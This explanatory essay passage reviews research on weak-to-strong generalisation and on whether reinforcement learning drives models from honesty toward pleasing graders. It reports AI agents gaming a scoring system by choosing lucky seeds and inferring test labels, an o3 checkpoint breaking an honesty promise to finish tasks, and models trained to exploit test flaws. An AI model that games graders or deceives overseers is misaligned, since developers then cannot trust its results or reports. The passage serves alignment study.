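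The method strengthens the student's existing tendencies. This helps if the student starts out closer to the truth than its supervisor, as it often did on the language tasks. But if the student starts out closer to what a rater would approve, the loss would reinforce that instead.

EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, repeated the test with a Qwen1.5 model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of them, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. Burns and colleagues had also found that this loss had little effect for models of about these sizes.

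Most of the other methods EleutherAI tried did not help consistently, including having the student relabel its own training data and discarding labels that disagreed with a probe of its activations. The researchers suggest that plain training may already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. They compare salience to a Bayesian prior, the probability given to a hypothesis before seeing the data. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, but the student's prior favours the truth. If relabelling went on indefinitely, they would expect the student to settle on whatever was most salient to it, even if that had nothing to do with the task.

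### A region where flawed labels still help

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the role of pretraining mathematically. In its model, a concept is a direction in *d*-dimensional space, and the correct answer for an input depends only on how far the input lies along that direction. The supervisor's direction is partly right, and the student adjusts its own by gradient descent on the supervisor's labels.

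Yao and colleagues consider hard concepts, for which the answers follow no overall linear or quadratic trend. On these concepts, a student has almost no gradient to follow if its initial direction is nearly perpendicular to the true one. A student without pretraining starts in a random direction, whose overlap with the true one is around 1/√*d* in *d* dimensions, or 0.01 when *d* is 10,000. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that such a student makes essentially no progress when *d* is large and the number of examples grows in proportion to it, even if every label is correct. The student therefore does worse than the weak supervisor.

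They represent pretraining as finding the direction along which unlabelled data vary most. If this is close enough to the true concept, the student begins inside a region where

slope · (student − truth) ≥ μ × distance² − φ × distance

The left side is positive when a step of gradient descent moves the student towards the true concept. The number μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull it there, and φ is a limit on how much the supervisor's mistakes distort the slope. With μ = 1 and φ = 0.2, the right side is 0.15 at a distance of 0.5, so the flawed labels still pull the student towards the true concept. At a distance of 0.1 it is −0.01, so the inequality no longer guarantees this. The guarantee holds only at distances greater than φ/μ.

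The proof guarantees a region that extends 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the true direction, depending on the function that turns inputs into answers. In simulations, the region extended to about 50 degrees.

Inside the region, the student's error approaches a ceiling that more training cannot remove. The bound on its squared distance from the truth tends towards

2φ²/μ² + a term that grows with the step size

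In the example, the first part is 0.08, so the bound on the distance never falls below about 0.28.

This bound proves a clear advantage for the student over its supervisor only if the supervisor's direction lies outside the region. A student with exactly the supervisor's direction would fit every label, so the slope there would be zero. If that direction lies inside the region, the inequality implies that the supervisor is within φ/μ of the truth, or 0.2 in the example, which is closer than the student's bound. In simulations, students with a good start did overtake their supervisor, but they slowly drifted back towards its level of error when trained too long.

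The theory supports the optimistic claim that a pretrained concept can make flawed labels sufficient. But in its model, pretraining supplies only one direction, with no rater concept that might lie closer to the supervisor's labels than the true concept does.

### Watching the effect appear during pretraining

Yao and colleagues also tested checkpoints saved throughout the pretraining of two open language models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. Models from the same families with about 1 billion parameters supplied the training labels for human preferences about helpfulness and for a dataset about harmlessness.

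Students trained from early checkpoints did poorly. For Pythia, they failed to beat their supervisor for roughly the first 15 checkpoints, then improved and eventually levelled off with some fluctuation. The more accurately a linear probe could read the preferences from a checkpoint, the better the student tended to do later. For Pythia on harmlessness, probe accuracy accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in student performance, and predicted it better than the checkpoint's loss on ordinary text did.

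The experiment's design partly explains this close relationship. The researchers kept each student's network fixed and trained only a linear head, so the student could use only features that were already linearly readable. The results are good evidence that pretraining supplies the features a student needs to outperform its supervisor. They provide less evidence about full fine-tuning, which can also strengthen weak features or build new ones.

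### When the student learns the mistakes too

Wentworth's window should close as the labels provide more information about the labeller's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this within a single pass through the data. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy measured against correct labels often rose at first and then fell. The student had seen each example only once, so it was learning the supervisor's general pattern of mistakes rather than memorising individual labels. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on language tasks, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

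*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes how a student can first correct its supervisor's mistakes and later learn to repeat them. Each example contains easy signals, hard signals or both. The supervisor can use only the easy signals, so it guesses when an example has only hard ones. But it correctly labels examples that have both, and the student learns the hard signals from these.

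A similar process could help with honesty. Suppose raters notice invented citations but miss misleading omissions. If many dishonest answers contain both, the raters will mark them down for the citations, and a reward model could learn to recognise the omissions too.

Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the student at some point early in training gives the true answer for every training example, including those the supervisor mislabelled. When they trained it until it fitted all the supervisor's labels, its accuracy fell to about the supervisor's level or lower, though they did not prove that this must happen. They suggest that, as in gradient starvation, examples stop changing the student once it fits them, so later changes come mainly from the mislabelled ones.

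A similar pattern appeared with altered images of handwritten digits. The student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 training examples, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. However, the student's accuracy varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The number of labels can matter even when student and supervisor have the same capacity. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for linear models that train until they fit their data perfectly. A student with *m* labels can reproduce only an *m*-dimensional part of its supervisor, and that part may contain proportionally more of the truth than of the mistakes. In some settings, the student does best with an intermediate number of labels, because too few give it too little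 information and too many make it copy the mistakes. When the student has few features relative to the number of labels, the features limit what it can reproduce, and more labels help. They also cite earlier experiments with language models in which adding labels from the supervisor eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable.

Developers who collect many ratings could avoid this by correcting them or by stopping training early, but both methods require some labels that are more reliable than the ratings.

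### Which mistakes a student can filter out

Accuracy alone does not determine how good a supervisor is. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. For a linear student that finds the best fit to unlimited data,

supervisor's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

student's error = representable part + *A*

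where each part is a squared error and *A* is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student inherits every mistake it can represent and filters out the rest. In an example with supervisors whose average squared error is 5, the student's error is 3 if the larger part of their error is unrepresentable and 6 if the smaller part is.

A capable language model can probably represent many human mistakes. By these formulas, a student that could represent all of its raters' predictable mistakes would filter out none of them, even if it also represented the truth well. Real fine-tuning is not linear and stops before it reaches the best fit, so the student can still learn the truth in preference to the mistakes for a while if the truth is more salient or faster to learn.

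Burns and colleagues varied the kind of mistake in the labels while keeping the number of mistakes the same. When they flipped labels at random, students became much more accurate than the labels, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn. When the supervisor was a simple probe that read some of the student's own features, the student could easily imitate it and barely improved on it. When the mistakes fell on the longest questions, students learned them much faster than they learned a small model's natural mistakes.

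They also made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's opinion. Average PGR on language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to about 0.05, although a few tasks still showed a clear gain. The students had the same pretrained knowledge of each task as before, but the supervisor's opinion was now an even easier feature to use.

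Researchers cannot tell from unlabelled data alone which situation they are in. Li and Cai construct two cases that look identical without correct labels, yet training on the supervisor's labels improves on the supervisor in one and makes things worse in the other. A limited number of correct labels can show which case applies. EleutherAI similarly concludes that developers would need a more reliable signal than ordinary human supervision to check whether a model had generalised as they hoped.

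### Newer methods and AI researchers

Plain fine-tuning has a built-in limit because its objective rewards agreement with the supervisor. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that a student trained to match its teacher's outputs gets the best possible score by matching the teacher, or some target derived from it, exactly. *Trust Functions* (2026) treats identifying correct labels as the main challenge, and addresses the problem by learning which of the supervisor's labels to rely on.

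*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a larger model that absorbed both the skill and the limits of its teacher, a small model specialised in mathematics. The larger model's score on graduate-level science questions rose from 38.9 to 54.4 percent, passing the teacher's 51.8. Its score on a test of following instructions fell from 26.3 to 25.9 percent, close to the teacher's 26.0. A method based on a contrast between models raised both scores, to 56.5 and 27.0 percent, although the differences on the instruction test are very small.

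The highest PGR on a preference task came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on training Qwen3-4B-Base with labels from a much smaller Qwen model. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

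Several of their methods rely heavily on the student's own representations. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's activations, without using the supervisor's labels, for a direction that gives consistent judgements when two answers swap places. The labels then determine which end of the direction means "better", and the method gives more weight to examples where the label and the direction agree. The student then trains on the reweighted labels, and a further stage rewards it for confident and consistent answers. Much of this amounts to finding a concept the student already has and then using the labels to identify it.

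This consistency is some evidence that the needed concept already exists, but it does not show that the concept is the value concept. A model that judged answers by whether a rater would approve them would also give the same judgement when two answers swap places.

The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this by choosing lucky random seeds or working out individual test labels. Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. One of the top methods produced an improvement of only 0.5 points, which was within the noise, when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. Wen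 and colleagues suspect they had not found a good way to draw out the model's own preferences.

### Small models' mistakes and human mistakes

In the original experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. This may not hold when the labels come from human raters. Human text describes at length how people misjudge things, so the GPT-4 models probably learned much more about those mistakes in pretraining than about how a particular small network misclassifies science questions.

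Burns and colleagues call this difference "imitation saliency" and warn that it may make their results too optimistic. Training a language model on human ratings probably lies somewhere between the ordinary experiments, where the student had to discover the supervisor's mistakes, and the experiment that printed the supervisor's opinion in every question. Where it lies matters a great deal, because PGR fell from about 0.2 to almost nothing between those two conditions.

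A second difference is that the students may have needed little help to produce correct answers, because the pretraining text probably included material similar to many of the language tasks. The same could be true of everyday honesty, since people write so much about it. It is less likely for questions that no person can answer reliably, because a model's knowledge may never have appeared in text in a form it could repeat.

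Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results by having young schoolchildren supervise a strong model. A more direct test of the rater concept would use adults and questions on which many people share a misconception. Researchers could train a student model on the adults' answers, including the mistaken ones, and then ask it about other misconceptions absent from the training data. The model would repeat those misconceptions, rather than correct them, if it had learned to predict people's answers instead of the truth.

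## Does further reinforcement learning keep the first concept it finds?

The concept that is easiest to learn when training begins may not be the one that earns the most reward in the long run. Student models trained on flawed labels, for example, often learned the task first and their supervisor's mistakes later. Reinforcement learning on a large model can run far longer than those experiments, so it matters whether the model keeps the concept it learns early.

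### Path dependence

Training is path dependent if the result depends on the route the weights take, as well as on the data and the reward. If a model that settles on honesty early tends to stay there, then whatever made honesty easy to find at the start determines the outcome. If every route leads to the same result, the model ends up with the concept that scores best, which is the concept of what raters will reward wherever raters make predictable mistakes.

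Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gave evidence for and against path dependence. In its favour, copies of BERT that researchers fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalised in completely different ways. Reinforcement learning is especially erratic, and the same set-up can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The evidence against path dependence includes grokking networks, which converge on the exact rule even after a long time on poor solutions. Researchers have also found that gradient descent reaches a given solution with about the same probability as randomly sampling weights that fit the data. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought the truth could lie in between.

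Varma and colleagues' experiments add to the case for low path dependence, because shrinking the training set made their networks lose a general rule they had already learned. But these experiments used supervised learning, where training provides the right answer to every example, whatever the network outputs. In reinforcement learning, a model gets feedback only on answers it writes, so an early habit also determines what it can learn from next.

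### The same training, different strategies

Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions with suggested answers, rewarding only correctness. They varied how often the suggestion was right. When it was right half the time, one of three training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in testing. When it was right 75 or 90 percent of the time, two of three runs did. When it was right 25 percent of the time or less, wrong suggestions had almost no influence by the end.

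If suggestions are right half the time, a model that always follows them earns only half the available reward. The same model trained without suggestions learned to answer 99 percent of the questions correctly, so a much better strategy was available. Only two of the three runs found it, although all three had the same reward and the same rate of correct suggestions.

The training method probably helps explain why a run can get stuck. It compares each answer with the others the model wrote to the same question, eight in this experiment. If all eight follow the suggestion, they are all right or all wrong, so training has no better answer to reinforce. A model that follows suggestions 99 percent of the time will do so in all eight answers on 92 percent of questions. But these runs lasted only 100 updates, and a longer one might have escaped.

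In larger models, too, the early direction of training tends to continue. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across eight models and seven algorithms, the dominant part of the weight change grew along a nearly straight line. Extrapolating from early training made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept over 96 percent of the reasoning performance. But one concept can still overtake another while the weights change steadily. The result also concerns prediction within a single run, and a second run might follow a different line.

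Soubki and colleagues also found early selection inside a model. They followed 15 features in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model during 20 steps of training on school mathematics. Features associated with high reward at the start generally became more active, and those associated with low reward became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five steps, but accuracy kept improving afterwards. The researchers had frozen the layers that computed these features, so training could not alter the features themselves, only how often the model wrote text that activated them.

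### How an early lead erodes

The Price equation, introduced earlier, gives the speed at which one strategy replaces another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar aim. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The basic idea needs only two factors: how likely a pattern of thinking was to begin with, and how far it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the same two factors.

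Suppose the value concept guides 90 percent of a model's answers and the rater concept guides 10 percent. Their average rewards are 0.90 and 0.95, because raters sometimes approve of mistakes. Let each training step multiply an answer's probability by *e* to the power of its reward and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. For answers guided by the rater concept, the factor ω in the first step is 1.046, so their share rises by

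0.10 × (1.046 − 1) = 0.0046

or about half a percentage point. The odds of the rater concept against the value concept grow by about 5 percent at every step. They start at 1 to 9, so the rater concept draws level after ln 9 ÷ 0.05, or 44 steps. After 100 steps it guides 94 percent of answers.

| Initial share of the rater concept | Steps until it draws level |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 92 |
| 0.1% | 138 |
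| One in a million | 276 |

If the rater concept starts out 100,000 times rarer, it takes only about six times as long to become dominant. In this idealised process, the better-scoring concept always becomes dominant eventually, and a rival that is easier for gradient descent to use at first can only delay this.

Real training uses a limited sample of answers, which makes rare strategies much more path dependent. A run of 100 steps with 512 answers per step produces 51,200 answers. A strategy that occurs once in a million answers has only a 5 percent chance of appearing in that run, and training cannot strengthen it until it appears. This sampling limit offers little protection against the rater concept if the pretrained model already flatters often.

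Practice can also help the concept that leads early in training keep its lead. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, analyses "rich-get-richer dynamics". Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, writes that rewarding a motivation makes the model act on it more often and become more skilled at the behaviour that follows from it. If practice raised the average reward for honest answers from 0.90 to 0.95 in the example, the rater concept would stop gaining influence.

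The skill effect could equally favour the rater concept. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model of these dynamics, points out that some motivations may improve faster than others. A model that reasons explicitly about reward may find effective strategies sooner through exploration, even if that reasoning helps little at first.

### Why varied training favours general strategies

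*Physics of RL* proposes that reinforcement learning on more diverse tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when its initial rarity and the task diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

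A calculation with the Price equation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model trains for 100 steps, divided equally among several environments. Each environment has its own local strategy, such as copying a pattern that its tests accept, which initially produces 10 percent of the answers there. A general strategy, working out what the grader rewards, earns the same reward but starts at 0.01 percent. The remaining answers earn nothing. Each step multiplies the probability of a rewarded strategy by *e*⁰·¹, or about 1.105, before rescaling.

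In the first step within an environment, ω is 1.094 for both strategies, so the local strategy's share rises by 0.10 × 0.094, or 0.9 percentage points. A step in any other environment leaves the local strategy almost unchanged but strengthens the general one again, if what the model learns there carries over.

| Number of environments | Local strategy after 100 steps | General strategy after 100 steps | Unrewarded answers |
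|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| 4 | 28% | 51% | 21% |
| 10 | 8% | 65% | 27% |

With one environment, the local strategy keeps its thousandfold lead over the general strategy because every step strengthens both equally. With ten environments, each local strategy gets ten steps of reinforcement, while the general strategy gets a hundred. The unrewarded answers also persist for longer because each environment gets a smaller share of the fixed amount of training.

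The result depends on learning carrying over between environments, as the commenter on *Physics of RL* also notes. If nothing carried over, the general strategy in the ten-environment case would finish at about 0.02 percent. Real models probably fall between full carryover and none, because a habit learned in one coding task should carry over to another more easily than to a conversation about grief.

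*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* derives a related effect for training on checkable answers. Even a correct strategy can lose probability if it is hard to apply and works only in a narrow field, because the model does better with methods that are easier and more widely useful.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. Doing what the user wants can also earn reward in nearly every environment, and so can honesty where graders reward it. More varied training should therefore favor the value concept over narrow rivals such as answer length or following suggestions. It gives the rater concept an advantage over an equally general value concept only if the graders' mistakes favor the rater concept, as in the example with rewards of 0.90 and 0.95.

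### Measuring a shift towards the grader

A model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developers behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed their graders would reward. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on such beliefs, which is close to how strongly the rater concept guides that behaviour.

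Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly, because capable models may recognise the test. One model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. Højmark and colleagues used synthetic documents instead:

1. They wrote articles, memos and other texts in which the grader prefers one option and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
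2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these texts and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each chose the first option.

The documents described what each party preferred and never how an AI responded, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. Most of the preferences concerned coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither option is better. The measure is

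gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the option) − logit(rate when the other party prefers it)

where logit(*p*) = ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds make it possible to compare a choice that a model nearly always makes with one that it makes about half the time.

The documents had to describe two parties with conflicting wishes. In early trials they described only one party's wishes, and the models assumed that other parties shared them. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. When the documents described a conflict, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

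Højmark and colleagues then tested checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader trended upward during the run, though more strongly on some tests than on others. The gaps between other parties changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at applying whatever they had read.

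In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. In this test's documents, the grader favored one of the two, honesty or finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership favored the other.

| o3 checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
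|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly 87 percent of the time before it had read any documents, so the documents had not taught it to be dishonest. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise in most cases, even though it had also read that the leadership wanted the task finished. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises well below the original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general.

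The o3 results count against the idea that a model keeps its first concept, because the grader's influence grew during training. They do not show a model starting with honesty and later abandoning it, because the early checkpoint already leaned slightly towards the grader. Both checkpoints also reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts on tests aimed at reward-seeking. The results come from one run, so they cannot show whether a second run would have had the same outcome.

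Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 points in versions trained to exploit flaws in their tests.

Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5. Probes could distinguish easily exploited environments from others, and this distinction grew during training. Pushing the activations away from the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The representation therefore guided behaviour, but the findings do not show how much of the representation came from pretraining.

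A model that pursues its grader's approval can still be wrong about what the grader rewards. OpenAI describes how a model may recognise that it is being tested, yet conclude that the test rewards obeying every instruction when it actually checks whether the model refuses dangerous ones. By the end of capabilities-focused training, some models' reasoning about such questions had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

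### Stopping early and staying close

If the value concept has an early lead, developers can try to stop training before that lead disappears. In the example with rewards of 0.90 and 0.95, the rater concept would guide 23 percent of answers after 20 steps and 94 percent after 100. A penalty on KL divergence from the starting model has a similar effect. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the rater concept guides 15 percent of answers under the best policy, however long training lasts, which is the same share as stopping after ten steps. With a coefficient of 0.01, its share is 94 percent.

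Both methods also limit what the model learns about the task, and developers run reinforcement learning for a long time to improve the model at the task. Both methods preserve whatever was in the starting model, including any tendency to flatter. *The Path Not Taken* argues that reinforcement learning naturally stays close to the pretrained model and largely preserves the directions its weight matrices use. But the grader's influence grew during the o3 run, which was also reinforcement learning, so the concept that guides a model can evidently change even when most of the model's structure is kept.

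Reinforcement learning can also target good behaviour directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained OpenAI models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Scores improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in fields the training had not covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

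Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B with 100 steps of training, but got much weaker results on two other models. They suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough to improve those models, which may also have had less room to improve.

These experiments show that reinforcement learning does not always make a model behave worse. They are weaker evidence about the concept behind the behaviour, because a model that seeks approval may also score well on alignment benchmarks. A model that holds up against hostile prompts may also still change over thousands of further training steps on a flawed reward. The effects of midtraining on aligned behaviour survived reinforcement learning for harmlessness in one experiment, but were small or inconsistent after reasoning training in another.

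Developers can instead change the reward so that the rater concept no longer scores higher. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait, though they have not tested this. In the example, a penalty of 0.05 on every answer guided by the rater concept would cancel its advantage. But developers would need a way to recognise those answers, most of which look the same as honest ones. In another method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, which narrows the gap between the instructions and the behaviour that is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still lead a model to generalise badly.

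More accurate ratings would remove the rater concept's advantage but would not put it at a disadvantage. If the graders in the example never made a mistake, both concepts would receive the same reward, and their shares would stay at 90 and 10 percent however long training continued. Correcting the reward therefore makes the final shares depend more on the starting shares.
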